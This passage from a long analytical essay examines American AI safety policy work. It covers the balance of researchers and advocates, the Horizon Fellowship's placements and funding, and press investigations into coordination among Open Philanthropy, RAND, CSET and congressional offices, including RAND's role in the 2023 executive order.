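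The calculation is correct, but it leaves out Muehlhauser's worry that a rule could also cause the disaster, perhaps by letting a less careful country take the lead. A rule with a 0.1% chance of preventing the disaster and a 0.1% chance of causing it would have no expected benefit, even before counting its costs. Green-Lowe thought the chance of causing it was very small. He noted that AI companies already pay high rents to stay in Silicon Valley and would be unlikely to move to China to avoid an audit. A reader answered that investment could shift abroad gradually without any company moving. Green-Lowe was willing to accept a small loss of American influence in return for a lower risk of catastrophe.

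Advocates might also damage the cause by being rude or by tying it to one party. Green-Lowe considered both problems easy to manage. He thought polite people who listen were unlikely to do harm, and in his experience about four hours of training each was enough to teach people to avoid partisan language. He also recommended hiring from both parties and backing only bills with sponsors from each.

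Another reader objected that advocates had already done the damage without being rude. They had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration, which adopted some of them, and that alone had turned Republicans against ideas they had not previously minded. Green-Lowe doubted that the hostility would last, since the Republican aides he met in 2025 were open to reducing catastrophic risks. But he agreed that pursuing an executive order with no Republican support had been careless. By his own account, the advocates behind the order made later legislation harder to pass, though they were presumably competent and polite. He then defended only the narrower claim that bipartisan advocacy is harmless.

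Green-Lowe rejected the idea that advocates should stay quiet to avoid provoking the industry. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and he argued that at least one of them was bound to notice an AI bill during the months it takes to get through Congress. A reader with Washington experience thought this made the two sides look too separate, since several lobbyists from one firm had represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund that year. Green-Lowe replied that he was counting people who might spot a bill, not measuring influence.

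### The people placed in government

Green-Lowe's count covers research and advocacy but omits the staff whom fellowships placed in government, its most important omission for judging how the work was divided. Yet on his own ladder, an aide who writes a bill is at level 0, closer to the goal than any advocate.

Placed staff could change the best ratio in either direction. An aide who understands AI can find and use a helpful report with less need for somebody to explain it. If 50 such people each did half as much as a full-time advocate to turn ideas into law, they would be equivalent to 25 more advocates, and the ratio would fall from 3.6 to 2.5. But informed aides also make advocacy easier, because they will meet with advocates and understand their requests. Each extra advocate then achieves more, so the shortage of advocates does more harm.

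Green-Lowe praised the technology fellowships for putting people in jobs where they could use and develop their expertise. He did not think this replaced advocacy, because knowing how AI and government work is different from being able to persuade people. The House ethics rules partly support his view, since they limit what a fellow may do for the sponsor. A fellow may also have a supervisor with no interest in AI, while an advocate can choose the issue and approach every office that might help.

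### Evidence since May 2025

No newer count of American researchers and advocates seems to have replaced Green-Lowe's. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 post by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, still relied on it. The post called for one advocate, or even three, for every researcher. These targets correspond to r = 0.5 and r = 0.25 in the model. Its author warned readers to discount the argument because CeSIA does advocacy itself.

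The same post also cites a worldwide count from 2025, which found about 500 people at 45 non-technical AI safety organisations, and suggests that about a fifth of them were advocates. That fraction comes from applying Green-Lowe's American ratio to the whole world, so it is not independent support for him. The count labels each organisation, and it lists 161 people at research groups and 79 at advocacy groups, a ratio of about 2 to 1. Another 223 worked at organisations labelled "governance", a mixed category that includes government bodies. Counting all of them as researchers would raise the ratio to almost 5 to 1. The count also omits RAND and Americans for Responsible Innovation. At most, it shows that researchers probably outnumber advocates elsewhere too.

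CeSIA's head objected that officials invite CeSIA to technical and diplomatic meetings partly because they see it as a serious organisation, and that a group known mainly for advocacy may no longer be invited. The post's answer was that mature policy fields have both inside and outside voices. If so, a research centre that turned its analysts into lobbyists could lose access that a new advocacy group would not gain. It would be safer to add advocates at separate organisations, though donors would then need to find more money or take it from research.

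Readers of *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* disagreed about how much was already known. One doubted that current safety practices were sufficient, and the author replied that requiring tests and incident reports would be the best way to find out. A professional policy advocate agreed that more effort should go into advocacy, but defended research on which messages work. The advocate described a trial with about 3,500 people in which job loss was the harm people brought up first, but one of the least effective at getting them to act. An advocate who had not seen the study might reasonably have led with jobs. Results like this are a reason to doubt that r is very low, but they support research on messaging, not the theoretical papers Green-Lowe had in mind.

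The number of advocates has changed since his count. The Center for AI Policy, which he had left out, has closed. Humans in Control (2026), which started in January 2026, is building a grassroots movement to make controls on AI an issue in the 2028 election. Americans for Responsible Innovation has also added lobbyists. If the number of researchers had stayed the same, 12 extra advocates would have brought the ratio of researchers to advocates down to 3 to 1, but reaching 1 to 1 would have taken 147.

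The number of lobbyists working on AI for all clients has grown much faster. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,311 in 2020. That is 64 for every advocate in Green-Lowe's count, but the comparison is misleading because he counted full-time equivalents, while Public Citizen counted everyone who lobbied on AI at all, for any client and on either side. If AI took up 5% of the average lobbyist's time, the 3,570 would amount to about 180 full-time workers, or roughly three for each of his advocates.

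Recruitment may explain part of the imbalance. The field has mostly trained researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year alone. It found only 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy, and at least a few of those had unfilled places. Public information on governance hiring was scarce, but unpublished data pointed to a need for experienced political operators. Fellowships cannot provide long experience, such as ten years in Congress.

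Green-Lowe thought money could solve this. Experienced lobbyists often have families and mortgages and will not leave a secure job for a group with only six months of funding, so he wanted donors to commit to several years at a time and pay for headhunters. He had taken all of 2024 to hire his own team of ten, one or two people at a time, because he could not be sure of his budget. At that pace, 15 organisations would need a year to hire the 147 advocates required for an even ratio.

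## What the fellowship placement records show

Green-Lowe's staff count left out the fellowships, so it doesn't show how many people donors have helped into government. The best records cover the Horizon Fellowship and its predecessor, Open Philanthropy's 2022 Technology Policy Fellowship. Open Philanthropy published the name and host of everyone in the first class. Since then, most available figures, including how many fellows find a placement and how many stay in policy, have come from Horizon, which uses them to attract applicants and staff.

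### From application to placement

The fellowship began with a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, later Horizon's co-founder and director, was helping to recruit there in 2019 and kept meeting people who understood AI well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He knew of few programmes that would train people with AI expertise for policy work. Open Philanthropy agreed to support a fellowship on a trial basis, and Zwetsloot ran it until he could set up a separate nonprofit.

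His account suggests that the funder had less of a hand in designing the fellowship than the 2021 announcement implied. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico, reports that Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, likewise said Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants and that Open Philanthropy took no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Open Philanthropy did keep some formal control, because fellows needed its agreement to stay for a second term. But if both men are right, a grantee noticed the shortage of trained people and the funder backed him.

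Applicants choose one of three tracks: the executive branch, Congress or a think tank. Applicants for the 2022 class submitted a CV, a personal statement, a short essay and a statement of motivation. Horizon now also interviews candidates, checks their references and gives them a short paid work test, according to its 2027 class announcement in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. Horizon does not require policy experience.

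Training lasts about ten weeks and is part-time and mostly online, so fellows can keep their jobs. They learn how agencies and committees work, practise writing memos for officials, and finish with a weekend in Washington. In 2022, fellows bound for Congress instead took three weeks of full-time, paid training in Washington. Open Philanthropy ran it with a partner organisation that had placed everyone it had trained.

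The fellows then decide which offices to approach as hosts, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. In 2022 candidates for think tanks and agencies had two months after their training to find a host, and candidates for Congress had three weeks. Anyone who did not find a host in that time had to leave the programme.

Horizon pays each fellow's salary, and the host directs the fellow's work. Junior fellows, who can go only to think tanks, start with a six-month term, and everyone else starts with a year. Both can renew for a second term. A fellow can also spend the first year at a think tank and the second in government, or the other way round.

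In 2023 the base salary was $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for junior fellows. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he did not want to pay so much that the programme attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. For the 2027 class the rates are $130,000 and $78,000, plus $17,000 in place of benefits and smaller sums for professional development and relocation. Horizon has also added a senior level, typically for people with at least 12 years' experience, that starts at $190,000. That is close to the top of the federal government's main pay scale, so few ordinary government jobs would let a senior fellow stay on without a pay cut.

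### Class sizes and hosts

The first class had 15 fellows and cost about $191,000 per fellow. The table sorts them by host and subject, using the list in Open Philanthropy's grant write-up and the biographies Open Philanthropy published that summer.

| Host | AI | Biosecurity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Federal agencies | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Congress | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only three of the 15 were AI fellows in government. One went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee.

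The Horizon Institute for Public Service says its second class had 20 fellows. Longterm Wiki, citing Horizon's annual review, gives 27 for the 2025 class. In a January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, Horizon put the 2026 class at 35, its largest so far, and said it had placed more than 80 fellows before that. These totals imply about 20 for 2024. Horizon named staff capacity, rather than money, as the biggest obstacle to further growth.

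No equally complete breakdown by host seems to exist for the later classes. In 2025 the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The newspaper did not say what period its count covered or whether it included committee staff. If the count goes back to 2022, a little under a fifth of all Horizon fellows had gone to Congress, compared with two of the 15 in the first class.

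The party split suggests that Horizon is not a Democratic project, which matters because Republicans had come to associate AI safety with the Biden administration. But it is little evidence of whether Horizon had an agenda. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025, so a programme would probably have had more fellows in Republican offices whether it had no agenda or wanted influence with the party in power.

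The programme was still growing in late 2026. Applications for the 2027 class closed on 30 August, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service planned to make most of its offers by the end of November. Recent hosts include the White House and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), according to Horizon's July notice to students. Horizon has also created an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with policy experience in executive offices as quickly as possible.

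The newer Career Accelerator, a part-time online course with mentors and career grants of up to $100,000, reaches more people at a lower cost. The first two groups had more than 60 participants in total, and Horizon committed about $400,000 in grants to them. It planned to expand to at least 100 to 150 participants a year. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) invited, among others, experienced policy professionals who had recently become interested in AI. The original fellowship mostly taught policy to technical people, so Horizon is now also recruiting people who already know policy.

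### How many find a place and how many stay

In January 2026 Horizon advertised a placement rate of 100%. Under the 2022 rules, however, an applicant became a fellow only after finding a host, so the placement rate for fellows was 100% by definition. The share of people who started the training and then found a host would be more informative. By July Horizon described its matching rate as "nearly 100%", so either someone had not been placed or Horizon had changed how it calculated the rate.

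A high placement rate is also weak evidence that hosts value the fellows, because a host gets a full-time specialist without paying the salary. An offer of a permanent job is better evidence. An aide told Politico that the Senate Commerce Committee had hired its Horizon fellow full-time. The Washington Examiner found that two fellows who had worked on export controls, one at a House committee and one at the Commerce Department, had received offers to continue in government.

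The estimated share of fellows who stay in policy has fallen slightly. When Horizon had placed a little over 50 fellows, Founders Pledge reported that all those who had finished were still in policy or public service, though it thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. In July 2026, Horizon put the share at "over 90%". Some decline is natural as a programme grows, and 90% would still be a very good result, since fellows could often earn more in industry.

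But "policy and government" includes think tanks, so a fellow who spent a year at CSET and then took a permanent job there would count as a success. Horizon's announcements do not say how many former fellows work for the government. Some fellows would also have worked in policy without the fellowship, and at least five of the first 15 already had. One had been a programme officer at the National Academies, and another had handled relations with Congress for the American Psychological Association. A third returned to CSET, where she had already been a fellow. Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked for the chip company Nvidia, is a better example of the intended effect. He went to Heinrich's office to work on technology, energy and the Senate AI Caucus.

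### Placement as a source of researchers

Two-thirds of the first class went to think tanks, so the fellowship at first mainly supplied researchers. Open Philanthropy was already CSET's main funder when it paid for a fellow there, and by October 2023 Horizon also had fellows at RAND. At the average cost per fellow, the ten think tank fellows would account for about $1.9 million of the $2.9 million spent on the first class, though the four junior fellows among them probably cost less than average.

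Some of the research fell outside the donor's main concern. One of the first fellows worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology on fairness in government software, the kind of present-day problem that critics accused Open Philanthropy of crowding out. Other fellows have gone to the conservative Heritage Foundation. If Open Philanthropy had wanted extra staff for its favoured research centres, it could have increased its grants to them instead of using a fellowship.

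Placement is most clearly distinct from research and advocacy when the host is a government office. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that a fellow in the Department of Health and Human Services helped run the programme that sent free COVID tests and masks to the public. No research centre or advocacy group could have done that work. A fellow's year at a think tank is closer to a research apprenticeship that may later lead to a government post.

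### Whether Horizon selects for belief

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both told Politico that nobody screened applicants for their beliefs. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, that had a somewhat different emphasis. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also said it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. By the time Politico published its article, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included this wording.

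These statements can all be true, because someone can be interested in catastrophic risk and also think people exaggerate it. But a preference for applicants with that interest affects who applies and who gets in, because people who worry about a danger are more likely to study it than people who think it is imaginary. The effect would be weaker now, since Horizon asked only for a demonstrated interest in emerging technology in its July 2026 notice.

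Three of the 15 biographies in the first class mention earlier work at institutes that study long-term or existential risk: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center on Long-Term Risk. That is a minority, but far more than a random group of technologists would include. Other fellows may have been interested in catastrophic risk without their biographies mentioning it. The evidence for later classes is mostly anecdotal. Someone close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows' opinions on export controls and effective altruism varied widely, and some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

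### The objections to funded fellows

Tim Stretton of POGO thought that congressional fellows should not draft bills or advise lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain financially. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had taken part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were proposing licences for companies that work on advanced AI, and Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could comply with a licensing system, so it would strengthen their hold on the market.

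Levine replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and had bought no shares. He argued that licensing would cost the largest companies most, since smaller ones build less dangerous systems and would not need a licence. Many AI experts disagree, according to Politico. Moskovitz promised that any profit from Anthropic would go to his philanthropy. That answers the charge of personal enrichment, but his foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic prospered. Another weakness in the financial objection is that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June, so a fellow who helped to write a licensing bill would hardly have been serving the company's interests.

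David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide their connection with Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He asked people to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, using a seemingly independent foundation to supply congressional offices with foreign policy experts.

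Open Philanthropy had listed the first class's members and hosts on its own website, so "hide" is too strong a word for that class. But Skaggs was right that outsiders cannot easily see who pays. Politico asked Zwetsloot what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy, and he did not answer. Grantable's summary of tax filings shows $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, of which Good Ventures gave 39%. About 58% came through three large sponsors of donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let donors give without appearing in the recipient's public records. The filings therefore don't show whether Moskovitz and Tuna supplied any of that money.

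Zwetsloot's main defence is that donors have no say in the work. Horizon has a written policy of independence from its donors and refuses money from anyone who seems to want a specific policy outcome. That should exclude a chip company trying to defeat a bill. Open Philanthropy could honestly pass the same test, since Muehlhauser had written in 2021 that nobody knew which intermediate goals to pursue. A donor who expects people with technical knowledge to take AI's dangers seriously can support a fellowship without having any bill in mind. Horizon's policy protects fellows from donors' instructions, but it does not address the complaint that donors' concerns influence which subjects have experts.

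The host offices mostly answered that elected members were in charge:

- Blumenthal's spokesperson said that the senator made his own decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan.
- Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior aides.
- Senator Todd Young's office said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy.
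- The House Science Committee said that its fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's own priorities.
- Senator Mike Rounds's office did not reply.

Supervision is a safeguard against a fellow who pushes a sponsor's bill, but it is less useful against omissions, because a senator is unlikely to notice an argument that was left out of a memo. Any aide with strong opinions could make the same omissions, though, and an office without an expert still has to get its information from somewhere. Zwetsloot argued that government needs its own specialists partly to avoid being overpowered by corporate lobbyists. That is the best argument for the fellowships, but it is an even better argument for Congress to pay for the staff itself. Zwetsloot agreed that fellowships should one day be unnecessary.

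Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign…*, reported that as late as October no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was then recruiting what looked like the first such person for his office. Committee staff have most of the technical knowledge in Congress, and the majority party hires most of them. Irwin therefore expected Democrats to choose most of the few AI experts in Congress if Republicans lost the House.

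### Senator Cruz's letters

A separate dispute over fellows in federal agencies began with Eric Schmidt. In March 2022 Politico reported that he was paying for his associates to work in the White House science office under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. According to Axios' *Scoop*, technology executives helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration this way. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, later told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook".

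In mid-2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department to ask whether they had used staff on loan to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* sets out his reasoning. The agencies had reported completing more than 100 required actions but hiring only 150 people for AI jobs, so Cruz inferred that outsiders must have done some of the work. He also cited the report about Schmidt and a March 2024 report that Moskovitz was paying for AI fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department.

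Cruz's inference was weak, because existing employees could have done much of the work. He also treated Moskovitz's philanthropy as part of "Big Tech", although companies cannot lend staff under the Act and Moskovitz had left Facebook many years earlier. The letters were an odd way to investigate the fellows, since only one of the three bodies that supposedly had Moskovitz's fellows received one. Cruz's complaint about secrecy was stronger, since he had no central list of assignments to consult.

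Cruz asked for documents and written answers by 15 July 2024. The committee's announcement and the Axios article came out before the deadline and contain no replies, and the Washington Examiner's 2025 article about Horizon does not mention any. Axios wrote that a Republican victory in the Senate that November could lead to a lengthy investigation. Republicans won, but Cruz became chairman in the same month that the administration he was investigating left office.

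Cruz had also complained about the shortage that the fellowships are meant to fix. Founders Pledge quotes him as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. By then, his committee had hosted and then hired a Horizon fellow.

### TechCongress and AAAS

When reporters asked about conflicts of interest, Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other organisations fund fellows in Congress. One is the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society whose fellows mostly have doctorates. Another is TechCongress, which typically places its fellows for 10 to 12 months. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in its 2026 class, its 16th, who work on AI and on other subjects ranging from data privacy to energy.

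The main difference between Horizon and TechCongress is that Horizon also places fellows in agencies and think tanks. In Congress, Horizon may well be smaller than TechCongress, which placed 15 people there in 2026 alone, as many as the Washington Examiner found for Horizon in its whole count. Attributing Congress's recent interest in catastrophic AI risk to the number of Horizon fellows would require explaining how so few people had such a large effect.

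These programmes show that Congress has long accepted staff on outside salaries. They do not settle the question about donors, since AAAS and TechCongress have sponsors with their own interests. A rule strict enough to satisfy Stretton would probably affect them too. AAAS, for instance, campaigns for federal research funding, so its fellows would have to stay away from science budgets.

### Training for advocates

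In 2025 a former employee of the Center for AI Policy complained that more than ten programmes trained people for AI safety research and none trained them to go directly into advocacy. The second claim was slightly wrong even then. A reader replied that one advocacy programme had just finished its first round, with promising results. The former employee thought it covered a broader kind of advocacy, including journalism, and wondered whether it was mainly for Europeans, but noticed that it spent a week on how to deal with policymakers.

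Washington still has far fewer courses for people who want to learn to lobby for AI safety than for those who want to write reports about it. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a research fellowship held there from June to August 2026, in which every participant completed a supervised project. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also took a class that year. Its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a senior fellow who handles national security partnerships at Britain's AI Security Institute, so these courses are no longer only for beginners. Horizon and TechCongress prepare people for government offices and, in Horizon's case, think tanks.

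Some Horizon fellows may still become advocates. Fellows in Congress learn how a bill moves and what an aide needs to know, which is much of what a lobbyist has to learn. An alumnus who joined an advocacy group could also count towards Horizon's figure for people who stay in policy. But Horizon has good reason not to create an official track into lobbying groups, because that would strengthen the suspicion that its other fellows are lobbyists too.

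The tax rules do not explain the lack of a separate programme for advocates. Teaching people how to lobby does not legally count as lobbying unless the course promotes a position on particular legislation, so even a private foundation could pay for classes on committee procedure or how to meet with an aide. Paying people to spend a year at a 501(c)(4) would be harder, since a foundation could not pay for the hours they spent lobbying. A programme for advocates on Horizon's model would therefore need some money from donors willing to give up the tax deduction.

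## What press investigations show about coordination

Since October 2023, reporters and politicians have described the donors, research centres and fellowships as a single coordinated network. "Coordinated" can mean four different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Shared funder: two groups take money from the same donor. Grant records can establish this.
- Shared people: someone has worked at both groups, or advises one while running the other. Published biographies are usually enough.
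- Shared information: people at one group send drafts or news to people at another. Outsiders need an email or a witness.
- Joint decisions: the groups agree on what to ask for, or on who will do which job. Outsiders need a record of the agreement or an account from someone who took part.

Donors could not have run a planned division of labour without some joint decisions. Shared donors, staff and research make such decisions easier but do not require them. Hospitals in one city, for example, may share all three and still compete for patients.

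### Politico's October 2023 investigation

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* is still the fullest investigation, and later critics have reused many of its findings and quotations. It argued that Open Philanthropy was steering lawmakers towards a focus on long-term dangers through a web of influence across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics of this influence feared that Congress would neglect present-day harms and that OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit.

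Politico had good evidence that the groups shared a funder, since RAND, CSET, CNAS and Horizon had all taken money from Open Philanthropy. The three senators leading on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Photographs showed at least two of the fellows at a Senate forum on AI that was closed to the press. CSET replied that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and CNAS said it took no institutional positions.

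Politico found a pattern in who supported licensing for companies that develop advanced AI, which was the closest it came to finding a joint decision. Matheny, his RAND colleague Jeff Alstott and Paul Scharre of CNAS all recommended licensing in 2023. Scharre had received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2020. Senator Blumenthal, who had a Horizon fellow, proposed a licensing system with Senator Hawley. Muehlhauser, who ran the grants, included licences for the most advanced models in his own list of tentative policy goals in April 2023.

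The pattern is striking, but licensing was also popular outside the network. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to adopt it, and the Center for AI Policy, which had no listed grant from Open Philanthropy, campaigned for it. Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company with much closer ties to Open Philanthropy, opposed it. Muehlhauser's list was public, so a grantee could have taken the idea from it without speaking to him. Politico published no message in which a funder asked anyone to support licensing.

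Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji told Politico that the network's members were "so homogenous in their ideology" and therefore "much more coordinated" than their critics. The members may well share an ideology, but people with the same opinions often propose the same policy without consulting each other.

### The licensing proposal at RAND

Politico's best document was an email from Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked in the Biden White House alongside Matheny. He sent it on 19 April 2023 to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed licensing proposal meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties. He described the proposal as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep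 it and his name off the public internet.

Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, confirmed the contents of the email and said Alstott had asked for privacy because the proposal "was not yet final". Alstott had already given the draft to 40 people whose job was to advise lawmakers, so it could influence a bill before it was final. That makes his request harder to justify than asking colleagues to keep a draft private while they comment on it.

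The disclaimer was accurate, since the proposal had not gone through RAND's review. But the aides presumably knew where Alstott worked, and RAND's reputation would have helped get their attention. RAND reviews the research it publishes, names the funder and lets opponents read the text, but the aides had none of these protections with a private proposal.

None of this shows that RAND broke the lobbying rules. The exception for nonpartisan analysis may have covered the proposal. Even if it did not, a few weeks of one scientist's time would cost far less than RAND's $1 million lobbying limit.

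The email is direct evidence that Alstott shared information, but mostly with people outside the network. Omidyar had his own money and technology policy programme. Alstott may also have sent the proposal to CSET or Horizon fellows, but Politico did not report this.

Matheny and Alstott also made their case in public. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee in June 2023 (transcribed in Hendrix, *House Hearing on AI*, 2023), and Alstott testified before a Senate subcommittee in September. CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, testified at both hearings (for the Senate witness list, see U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-136*, 2023). Two research centres with a major funder in common therefore supplied four of the eight witnesses at the two hearings.

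Committees choose their own witnesses, so the testimony is better evidence of the two centres' standing than of any arrangement between them. The June panel also included Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who has complained of "AI governance hype". The September testimony still affected Senator Mitt Romney, who said that Alstott and the other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

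### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that its work had contributed to new export limits and to an important executive action due the following week. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long list of tasks on AI.

That December, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4, on safety and security. Senator Cruz summarised the report in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Matheny had openly said that RAND helped with the drafting, while a RAND spokesperson called the help initial recommendations for some provisions. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an initial recommendation can include pages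 of suggested text. Neither shows how much of RAND's wording the White House kept.

The testimony and the order do not support Cruz's written claim that the order contained all six of the recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate six weeks earlier. Three of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), concerned the largest AI systems, and the table compares these with the order as printed in the Federal Register (2023). The other three concerned sharing information about safety problems and screening synthetic genes.

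| What Alstott proposed | What the order required |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters should report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone running a very large job | Owners must report the clusters; the Commerce Department must propose rules on identifying foreign customers of cloud providers |
| Developers of the most powerful models should have to protect them from theft | Developers must report what protection they have |
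| Independent assessors should test these models, and the government could hold back unsafe ones | Developers must report the results of their safety tests |

Alstott wanted companies to meet certain standards, but the order mostly required them to report their activities to the government. It did not require a licence or give the government power to stop a model. The proposal Alstott had taken to congressional aides in April therefore did not become policy, even in the document RAND influenced most.

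One detail suggests, though only weakly, that the drafters used RAND's work. Alstott had said that the rules could apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the order used the same figure. However, it is a round number that others may have been discussing.

The order's threshold for clusters was much higher than Alstott's example of 10,000 advanced chips. It was set at a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time, could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision then common in training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Somebody in the government had apparently decided to leave out most of the clusters that Alstott wanted to cover.

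RAND's main defence, given by Hiday, was that its guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis and that the roughly $15 million it received from Open Philanthropy that year had no bearing on its recommendations. The terms of Open Philanthropy's gifts are consistent with this defence. In October 2023 it gave RAND another $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he divided the money among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a research fund. It made a smaller gift on the same terms in 2024.

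Letting the recipient decide is nearly the opposite of deciding jointly. But Muehlhauser, who recommended both gifts, knew Matheny's views on AI well, so he could expect RAND to produce work he would value even if he didn't influence its analysis.

The episode is harder to reconcile with a division of labour. In the earlier example of the stolen model, an analyst wrote the paper, an advocate took it to a senator and a fellow drafted the law. At RAND, a few people wrote a proposal, shared it with about 40 congressional aides, testified about the subject and supplied draft text to the White House, all in little more than six months and without needing an advocacy group. Green-Lowe's method, which relied on job titles, would have counted Alstott as a researcher.

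Ash Carter had done much the same with the Nunn-Lugar Act, and officials may prefer to hear from the person who understands the proposal best. But readers of RAND's later research on AI rules have to remember that some of its staff had already promoted a particular approach.

### The House letter to NIST

The order gave new work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a small agency that was setting up an AI Safety Institute. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST about planned grants for safety research. They objected that NIST had announced no competition for the money, and that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and give no evidence for their claims.

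In Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, Lucas's spokesperson said that three days after Biden signed the order, NIST told committee staff it intended to fund two outside groups. According to the spokesperson, NIST then did not mention the plan at a public session in November or in a briefing for congressional staff in December.

The letter did not name the groups. An AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, both anonymous, told Politico that one of them was RAND. The specialist's employer may have had its own reasons to dislike RAND's proposals. But the letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on biological risks as an example of work without academic peer review, so the members clearly had RAND in mind too. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process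 and had not made a decision.

If the sources were right, RAND might have helped write an order that gave NIST more work and then received federal money to do some of that work. That would be a good reason to insist on open competition, whoever RAND's private donors were.

Not all the members were hostile to safety research. Two months later, Lofgren joined a request for an extra $10 million for the institute, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024).

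### People with posts in several places

There is extensive evidence that the organizations shared people. The table lists the people who come up most often in the reporting. The source for one of the links, Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, is VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*.

| Person | Posts with the Washington groups or their funder | Ties to AI companies |
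|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founded CSET; runs RAND; former adviser to Horizon | Became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 |
| Remco Zwetsloot | Worked at CSET; co-founded and directed Horizon | – |
| Jeff Alstott | RAND scientist; worked in the White House with Matheny | – |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants | Sat on Anthropic's four-member board in 2023 |
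| Holden Karnofsky | Former chief executive of Open Philanthropy | Sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board until 2021; married to Anthropic's president |
| Tasha McCauley | Adjunct scientist at RAND | Sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023 |

The Washington Examiner found that Horizon's senior director for programmes also came from CSET. Matheny is the most important link. He hired some of the people who later built the fellowship, he advised it, and he ran a think tank that took its fellows. He would have known what both the researchers and the placement programme were doing, and could have passed information between them informally.

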